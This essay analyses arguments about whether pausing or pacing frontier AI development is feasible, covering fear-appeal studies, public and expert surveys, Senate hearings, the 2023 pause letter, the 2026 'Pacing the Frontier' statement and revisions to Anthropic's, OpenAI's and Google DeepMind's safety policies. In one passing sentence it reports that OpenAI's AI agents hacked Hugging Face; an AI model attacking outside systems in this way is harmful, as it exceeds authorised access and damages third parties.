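Health researchers have long debated whether it helps to frighten people without giving them a remedy they believe in. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totaling about 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The messages worked better if they also assured people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help, but the analysis found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

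Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, analyzed a much smaller set of experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy, and came to the stricter conclusion that a greater threat changed behavior only if people had confidence in the remedy. If this is right, a campaign that convinces people that AI is dangerous and that nobody can do anything about it will not change their behavior. If the more lenient conclusion is right, the campaign would have some effect, but less than one that offered a credible measure.

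Neither analysis transfers easily to AI. A smoker can quit without anyone else's cooperation, but a voter can't carry out a safety measure such as inspecting a data center. To act, the voter has to believe both that the measure would work if governments adopted it and that one more signature or phone call would make adoption more likely. Climate change is a closer comparison because it also needs collective action, but Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that psychologists disagree about whether dire messages and messages about solutions interact to raise or lower belief in climate change.

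### Experiments about AI

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, ranked last.

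Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test doesn't show that. When people have to choose between messages, one theme must come last even if all six would move people to act. The test had no control group that saw no message, and participants weren't asked to take any action. Three messages per theme is also very few, and one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers, most of whom work for groups campaigning on AI, suggest that people recoil from reminders of death and struggle to imagine exponential growth, but a ranking cannot confirm either explanation.

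In a less prominent finding from their focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The health research would lead us to expect this from people who are seriously worried and have no public remedy in mind, although focus groups can only suggest the pattern.

Another experiment varied how soon people were told AI could threaten jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. Being given a date made people slightly more worried overall, but only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about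 losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable than the earlier ones. The dates hardly changed support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation, so telling people that AI was coming soon neither led them to demand action nor made them give up on it.

The largest of these experiments tested political messages. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions.

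The pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet the balanced statement, like the optimistic one, made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, possibly because each statement ended with the politician promising to act, which could make a petition seem unnecessary. The promise can't fully explain the drop, though, since the pessimistic statement included one too.

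Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. The discussion paper has not been peer-reviewed, and it concerns jobs and economic policy more than catastrophic risk. Still, it shows that an experiment that measures only opinions can miss effects on action, and may even get the direction of those effects wrong.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies told one group that an AI safety measure could work and another that it could not. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. All participants would read the same description of an agreement between the United States and China to limit the largest training runs, with inspections. One group would then read the opinion of an expert who thinks inspectors would catch nearly all serious cheating, a second would read the opinion of an expert who thinks they would miss most of it, and a third would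 read no opinion. Experts disagree about this, so the researchers could use real opinions.

It would not be enough to ask whether people support the agreement. Someone who thinks that inspections will fail has a perfectly good reason to oppose it, without any rationalization. The researchers should therefore ask separately how good the result would be if both countries complied. The possible answers would point to different explanations:

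- If the pessimistic group rates even full compliance as less desirable, people are behaving like Aesop's fox.
- If that rating stays the same but fewer people will sign a petition, they still want the agreement and think that effort would be wasted.
- If the pessimistic group becomes less convinced that AI is dangerous, the verdict on the remedy has spread to the problem.

A fourth group could read that the technology works but governments will refuse to sign. This would test whether people treat political obstacles differently from technical ones. The researchers should also offer participants a real petition, because few people in the 2026 study did what they said they would.

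The sample would have to be large. Suppose 45% of one group would sign and 42% of another, a gap like the one that Battiston and colleagues found in people's intentions. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.58) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300 people,

or roughly 17,000 for all four groups. Detecting a gap in actual signatures, when only about 3% sign, would be a different calculation and would depend on how much the experts' opinions moved that small group.

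A public survey would also miss some of the people whose beliefs matter most. In the two-developer game, whether the developers raced depended on whether each thought its rival was likely enough to pace. A version of the survey for officials and company employees would have far fewer respondents, but they would be closer to the actual decisions.

### What people want, what they expect and what they think others want

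Without that experiment, surveys are the best available evidence, and they show a wide gap between what people want and what they expect. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements among experts. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy in 2024, and 29 took part. Of those who answered the question, 86% thought it desirable to have robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, through treaties or international bodies, but only 28% thought it likely.

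The experts were more divided about severely restricting larger and more capable models for safety reasons. While 48% found this desirable, 82% either thought it unlikely or chose the neutral answer. In addition, 81% thought that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% thought this undesirable.

Ojanen and colleagues describe the options that experts most want as seeming less "feasible", but the survey asked how likely those options were, not how feasible. Many experts were unsure. On global governance, 36% chose the neutral answer, nearly as many as the 37% who thought it unlikely. About 22 people answered each question, so each person accounts for nearly 5 percentage points, and few of the experts came from industry.

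The panel shows that people, or at least specialists answering a survey, can keep wanting something they don't expect to get. It can't show whether they would want global governance even more if it seemed likely. Many experts praised citizen participation, but they ranked it last among priorities for governing AI. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may be the reason, though the experts may have thought the other items more important.

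The general public also says it wants more caution. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, but Gallup does not, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* also reports that people in both parties believe government has done too little to regulate AI.

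Support of this kind can be widespread but weakly held. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of people knew that language models work by prediction. Many people asked about a pause or a licensing scheme have probably never thought about it before, so their answers may depend heavily on the wording and could change once opponents describe the drawbacks. The 64% figure in the Battiston study is also less specific than it looks, because it covers any intervention on AI and automation, including help for the industry.

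A government might ignore strong public support for a policy if it underestimated that support, and citizens might keep quiet if each thought that few others agreed. Beliefs about what other people believe or want are called second-order beliefs, and on climate change they are badly wrong. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but respondents guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Andre and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern among about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but on average people guessed that only 43% would.

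There appears to be no published equivalent for slowing or regulating AI. Researchers could ask a national sample whether they support a specific measure and what share of their fellow citizens they think support it. They could then ask legislators and their staff the second question, since their misjudgments of public support would affect policy more directly.

The climate results may not carry over to AI. People who have no idea what others think may guess around 50%, so if true support is 80%, they will seem to underestimate it by 30 points. Such guessing can't fully explain the American climate results, because the guesses there were well below 50%, but it could easily explain a similar gap on AI. Americans have also argued about climate policy for decades, so most of them have an opinion that others can misjudge. If people form their views on an AI treaty while answering the survey,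 there may not yet be a stable level of support to underestimate.

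## Infeasibility arguments in hearings, open letters and public debate

Witnesses at hearings help shape legislators' views of what is feasible. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. She found that participants shared three understandings of AI: that it will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with national values.

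William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to see a pause as infeasible. Blumenthal's statement was a prediction. An investor could reasonably stop there, but the chairman of a subcommittee also has to ask what would happen if he tried to bring about a pause. Blumenthal also complained that there are few law enforcers, so he presumably wants more of them and may have given up on a pause without giving up on regulation.

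Leach quotes what she calls representative passages but doesn't count how often each theme came up, and she mentions no second coder who checked her groupings. She also set out to look for industry's influence. She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but her appendix puts only 8 of the 21 solely in that category. Another five had partial or former ties to the industry, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a pause. Leach acknowledges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never called AI inevitable, but she infers from the choices he described that he assumed it was.

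An analysis like this can show which arguments people made and which went unanswered, but it is much weaker evidence of who persuaded whom. Leach describes senators taking up the industry's ideas, but Senator Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. To find an effect on votes, a researcher would have to compare what senators sponsored and voted for before and after the testimony, ideally alongside the records of similar senators who didn't hear it.

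In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analyze one text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of its present harms. They argue that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined, which narrows the policies people consider. But they also read the text on extinction as calling for an international "off switch" and the text on present harms as urging people to refuse harmful systems, and neither proposal makes sense if the path is fixed.

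### The 2023 letter and four objections

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable." More than 30,000 people signed, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom." The letter's failure is therefore good evidence that a request alone won't stop a race, but weak evidence about how a pause would go if governments tried to impose one.

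Some critics objected to the letter for reasons other than feasibility. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, thought it was full of hype about what the models could do. Most objections about feasibility, or close to it, were versions of four arguments.

**The technology is already out.** Dally told the senators that anyone can get hold of AI algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. Arati Prabhakar, then the White House's science adviser, responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying, "I'm not sure there is a single plug." The objection holds for models whose weights people have already copied. But the letter was about training more powerful models, and the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not cover systems already on the market and addressed only a very small pool of actors.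 If developers come to need far fewer chips, as Barnett expects, that pool will grow and the objection will get stronger.

One argument against a pause in AI development is that rivals will not stop. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing a debate among forecasters and activists, adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply, so an unenforced pause would hurt them most.

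One reply is that whoever is ahead can use the lead to pause. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and still be first. Some debaters called this a "surgical pause." But nobody knows exactly how long the lead is or when dangerous AI will arrive. By September 2026, Chinese models were by some measures as capable as American ones, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), so any such pause may now have to be very short.

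A signatory gave a different reply in the forum thread *FLI open letter*, arguing that Americans are 4% of the world's population and that by racing they impose the risk on everyone else without their consent. This may be a good reason for the US to stop, but it doesn't make China more likely to stop.

**Nobody can enforce it.** The computer scientist Andrew Ng saw "no realistic way to implement a moratorium" unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be terrible policy. So he conceded that governments might be able to implement one, but objected to their doing so. Participants in the debate broadly agreed on how enforcement would work, though nobody had tested the design. Governments would ban models above some amount of training computation, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export chips to countries that did not take part.

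The Internet Governance Project, a group of policy analysts, makes the harder objection that even if inspectors reliably caught cheating, the complying governments could not force a large and powerful state to stop. That is probably true, but whether they need to depends on each state's incentives. If each state prefers joint restraint and can resume its own work soon after it catches a rival cheating, the fear of restarting the race may hold the agreement together. If each state does better by racing whatever the others do, the analysts are right and detection won't help.

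They also say that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. That is much more demanding than a moratorium covering only the few companies able to train frontier models. Criticizing the broader version is fair only if the number of such companies can't be kept small.

**A pause only postpones the problem.** Nobody in the debate would defend the simple six-month pause the letter had asked for. Most thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. It could also make things worse by creating a "compute overhang." Chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies would use all the improvement at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump instead of gradual progress.

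The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power a given budget buys grows by 40% a year, it would be about 18% greater after six months, which sounds manageable, but nearly double after two years. Governments could soften the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

The better reply to the objection that a pause "only postpones the problem" is that a delay is worthwhile if somebody uses the time. Supporters of a surgical pause want it to come late, when safety researchers have more advanced models to study. Others would pause until governments had set up a regulator to vet frontier models, as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Either plan could fail, but the objection applies to a pause with no plan for the time.

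### The comparison with climate delay

Climate politics has seen similar arguments. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change without denying it. It sorts them into four groups, according to whether people use them to shift responsibility to others, promote weak solutions, emphasize the downsides of acting, or justify giving up.

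"Rivals will not stop" is close to what they call the "free rider" excuse, the claim that other countries will exploit anyone who goes first. The claims that the genie is out of the bottle and that nobody can enforce a pause resemble "change is impossible," which belongs to the surrender group along with "doomism," the belief that any action now comes too late. The argument about postponement has no obvious counterpart on the list, perhaps because every ton of carbon left in the ground reduces warming, while a dangerous model that arrives a year late may be just as dangerous.

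Lamb and colleagues based their list on their own expertise and refined it with news articles and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. They did not measure how common the arguments are or whether they persuade anyone. They say the arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. In their view, an argument becomes a delaying tactic when it misrepresents the problem or implies that action is impossible.

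It would be unfair to apply the label to everyone who doubts that a pause can work. Climate scientists agree on the main danger, and wind and solar power already work, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how great the danger is, and no country has inspected another's training runs. A person who has studied the monitoring proposals and thinks they would miss too much is contributing to the debate and may well be right.

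Critics objected that the original list ignored who was speaking and why. Lamb and Mattila (2025) then suggested, in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, judging intent by a speaker's interests, behavior and track record. They think such judgments can only be more or less likely. Nvidia sells the chips that a pause would leave idle, so Dally had an interest in calling restraint hopeless. But people with an interest are sometimes right, and leading AI companies also have interests when they call for a slowdown. It may be more useful to ask whether the doubter would support work on the obstacle. The analysts at the Internet Governance Project, for example, concede that research on verification might help.

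### Asking for less than one wants

Lamb and colleagues also describe "policy perfectionism," in which people ask for too little because they fear losing public support. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, accuse much of the AI safety community of something similar. They say researchers, investors and politicians keep telling them that stopping progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would be great but is infeasible. In Leahy and Gabe's account, these people believe that asking for a halt would make them look extreme and lose them influence over more modest measures, so they ask only for what seems achievable and avoid outright lies.

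Leahy and Gabe call this lying anyway, because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They also think it is bad strategy. When they ask for a halt, people tell them that most of the safety community disagrees. They say "YOU ARE the Overton window" to anyone who feels trapped by that window, meaning the range of policies that people consider respectable.

Suppose that 60 of 100 experts privately want a halt, but only 10 say so. An official who goes by public statements will put support at 10%. The other 50 who want a halt see the same 10% and stay quiet, so in this case the belief that a halt is too extreme to support publicly is self-fulfilling. If each of those 50 would speak once 30 experts had, persuading 20 of them to speak sooner would lead the remaining 30 to speak too.

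But if only 15 experts want a halt, nothing would change even if all 15 said so. Several people who replied to the post suspected that this was closer to the truth, and one worried that Leahy and Gabe would treat honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe's only evidence is their own conversations. An anonymous survey of the people they have in mind would be better evidence.

The most popular reply was that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. Another commenter, who works in animal advocacy, doubted that any social movement would have got far without compromise. An adviser who has one meeting with a minister might reasonably spend it on a proposal the minister could adopt. Some modest measures also build skills that governments would need to enforce a halt, such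 as tracking chips or evaluating models. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, warns that climate advocates can cause delay if they insist on transformational change and reject incremental steps.

The campaigner in the minimum-wage example could also compromise by asking for $15 while saying openly that $20 would be better, which misleads nobody. This may reduce the campaigner's credibility, and the two sides mainly disagree about how much. One commenter thought it might even help, since a radical demand can make a moderate one look reasonable. Not every modest measure builds capacity. A voluntary policy under which a company judges its own compliance, for example, produces very little that a future inspector could use.

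### Missing tools as a reason to build them

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It soon had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

The signatories accept two of the skeptics' main premises. They write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier. They reframe the lack of tools as a reason to build them, and ask the US government to support an international effort to do so.

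The signatories ask only for the option to slow down later, which makes the statement much easier to sign than the 2023 letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. In the two-developer game, this could raise each developer's estimate of how likely the other is to pace.

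However, signing a letter takes little effort and does not commit the signer's employer to anything. A company could also support research into pacing tools while developing AI as fast as before, and cite the unfinished research as its reason for not slowing down. Schulman seems aware of this, since he wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

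The Internet Governance Project had already objected to this approach in June, when Anthropic offered to research what a credible slowdown would require. Its analysts had tried to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, and they learned that the hard part was getting rival states to commit rather than working out what to build.

The analysts are right that tools are not enough. But one disappointing experience with cyberattacks doesn't show how reluctant states would remain if they had a working method of inspection. The analysts would have much stronger evidence if governments turned down a tested method.

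### The reactions of September 2026

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for coordinated pacing. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should be slower. Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Amodei explained that models at that time were not powerful enough to act coherently in the world or carry out serious cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

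President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that "whoever wins AI, wins," and that critics were raising things that "won't happen." He thought the prize for racing was enormous and the danger small, which would make racing the dominant strategy, but he did not claim that a slowdown was infeasible. Better inspections would therefore not address his objection, though evidence about the danger might.

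Beijing raised a different objection. Amodei had also urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook." Yet *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's head of state security had just called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Chinese officials rejected a proposal that combined cooperation with containment, so they might still accept some limits, though their warnings about risk are not an offer to accept inspectors.

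Smaller companies worried about who would be in charge. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name." OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Clément Delangue's company, Hugging Face, in July, but he too objected to a few leading labs deciding on safety in private. The investor Bill Gurley said that regulators must not be people the leading labs know.

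These objections apply to a slowdown that the leaders design for themselves. They affect political feasibility because companies will lobby against a rule they expect to entrench their larger rivals. Evaluators with no ties to the leading labs, or rules that apply only to the largest training runs, would address some of the objections. Even the supporters disagreed about the legal obstacles. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, while Altman said they could begin without waiting for waivers or legislation.

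Other critics thought no coordination was necessary. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* reports that Mark Zuckerberg said every lab had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Senator John Cornyn said developers were free to slow down, but added, "Their competitors won't."

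Cornyn's second remark undermines his first, and it explains why Amodei and Altman were asking for coordination. John Strand, who owns a security company, put the point better in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* when he said that a slowdown works only if each side expects the other to join. He doubted that restrictions by single companies or countries would hold until the United States, China and the major labs were negotiating together. But he also recalled that the nuclear powers began discussing limits once the consequences of their arms race became serious enough.

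## How developers' policies have restated and postponed obstacles

When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, their companies both had written rules about when to hold a model back. Developers write these rules and can revise them, so each new version shows what the company thinks it can do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a promise to pause. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

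### The promise and its exits

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. More dangerous capabilities would require ASL-3 and then higher levels, which the company left largely undefined. If its models outpaced its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models." In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints an exchange in which a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied by quoting the sentence about pausing and called the conditions "very clear."

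The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the policy's versions for the research organization GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

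The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists smaller changes that followed. In March 2025, the company dropped a commitment to work out the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Hubinger had cited much the same commitment as a reason to take the policy seriously. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

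Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are good. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. In its later announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) writes that the ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible," at reasonable cost, but the company had narrowed that standard just before it had to meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says people at Anthropic understood "ASL-3 security" in two ways, one achievable but not very ambitious and the other ambitious but not reasonably achievable.

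The safeguards against misuse are a clearer success. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this largely because the policy required it. Other departments had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the same checks. He doubts this work would have happened without the policy, though he is unsure it was worth so much effort. He also says the goal turned out to be achievable. This suggests that nobody could be sure of it when Anthropic made the promise, so a company that promised only what it knew it could do might never have found out.

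### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise is that a pause by one company might do harm. If it stopped while others carried on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead." This is the objection that a measure is useless if only one developer adopts it. Anthropic based its decision on a forecast, since it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen."

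Anthropic also says that the safeguards for higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action." It cites a RAND report that judged the strictest standard for protecting model weights currently unachievable. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders think there is a reasonable chance that within two years the company will have models that need protection from state-backed hackers. He sees no plausible way to be ready in time except to pause, possibly for years, or to prioritize security so far above everything else that the effect would be similar.

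So Karnofsky is calling it infeasible to meet the requirement while keeping up with rivals. The 2023 promise was written for this case, since a company whose safeguards weren't ready was supposed to wait. Waiting may still be a bad idea, but the argument for that depends on what rivals would do in the meantime, so it leads back to the first reason.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that persuaded other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, and the results didn't show that it was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*,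 says that rigid lists of requirements miss some of the biggest risks, while requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort.

Karnofsky adds that the old policy created bad incentives. If a finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a pause, the staff who assess the model have a strong reason to find that it hasn't. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment that a company judges for itself. The company could fix it by having an outsider make the judgment, but Anthropic instead removed the requirement to pause. It says there are no well-established organizations or procedures for reviewing its risk assessments. That is a reason to introduce outside judges slowly, but it doesn't justify doing without them permanently.

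### What took its place

For each capability threshold, Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for AI that could make as much AI progress in one year as was made in two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use it, or steal it, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund unusual security research, keep central logs of AI development, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish the results.

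Many of these plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals." Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports cover some models that only its staff use. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

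A conditional promise to delay survives in an appendix. It applies to highly capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

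In a third situation, a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

The most likely situation is probably that several developers are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. In that case, the appendix requires no delay. Even fairly careful rivals could fail to trigger the second promise. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of producing strong evidence, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

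According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to similar decisions if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, but it admits that it often won't have enough information. Uncertainty about rivals kept the strict safeguards in place under the old rule, but under the new one it lets work continue with weaker safeguards.

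Karnofsky doesn't expect the appendix to achieve much beyond signaling the company's intentions. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the two-developer game, such a rival races whatever happens, so nobody gains by pacing alone. If he is right, only a law or an enforceable agreement would slow these companies down, whatever Anthropic promised. He declines to name them, so his claim is hard to check.

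### Correction or broken promise?

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, and to do so early rather than wait until the promise was tested. He still thinks the company broke its word. People supported Anthropic, or went to work there, partly because they believed it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent, and expects the episode to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

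Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change dramatically, as first attempts usually do, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. He wanted the policies to push companies to work on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. He regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

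The escape clause supports part of this defense, because it made the promise conditional from the start. But the 2024 clause dealt with a rival reaching a dangerous capability first. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach one, even if the added risk is not small.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they already doubted that the company would ever pause. They note that the new policy did not lower any safeguard already in place.

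They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. This criticism is stronger than the complaint about the lost pause, because Anthropic can't justify these gaps by pointing to its rivals. A developer can commit to a safety budget, or let an outsider read its reports, without falling far behind.

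### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their own rules depend on what rivals do before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says the company's own use of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

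OpenAI's clause is more specific than Google DeepMind's. An outsider could at least check whether OpenAI had announced a change and named the rival. In its clause, Google DeepMind doesn't specify how many companies would have to act, or what it would do if only some did.

Such clauses assume that one more unsafe model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. Even if that is true of each developer, the combined added risk can be large. Suppose the first unguarded model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and each later one adds 2 percentage points. Four more developers would raise the chance to 18%, though each could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay ahead of the rival's limits the damage, but a company can meet it with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

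### Five ways to handle an obstacle

These documents contain at least five ways of dealing with a requirement that a company thinks it can't meet.

| What happens to the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| It becomes a recommendation | Anthropic on the industry-wide safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| It comes to depend on rivals | Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
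| It passes to government | Anthropic: "effective government engagement on AI safety is both necessary and achievable" |
| It moves to a later date | Amodei on rules stricter than testing: "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves" |
| A nearer goal replaces it | Anthropic will "explore ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to achieve unprecedented levels of security" |

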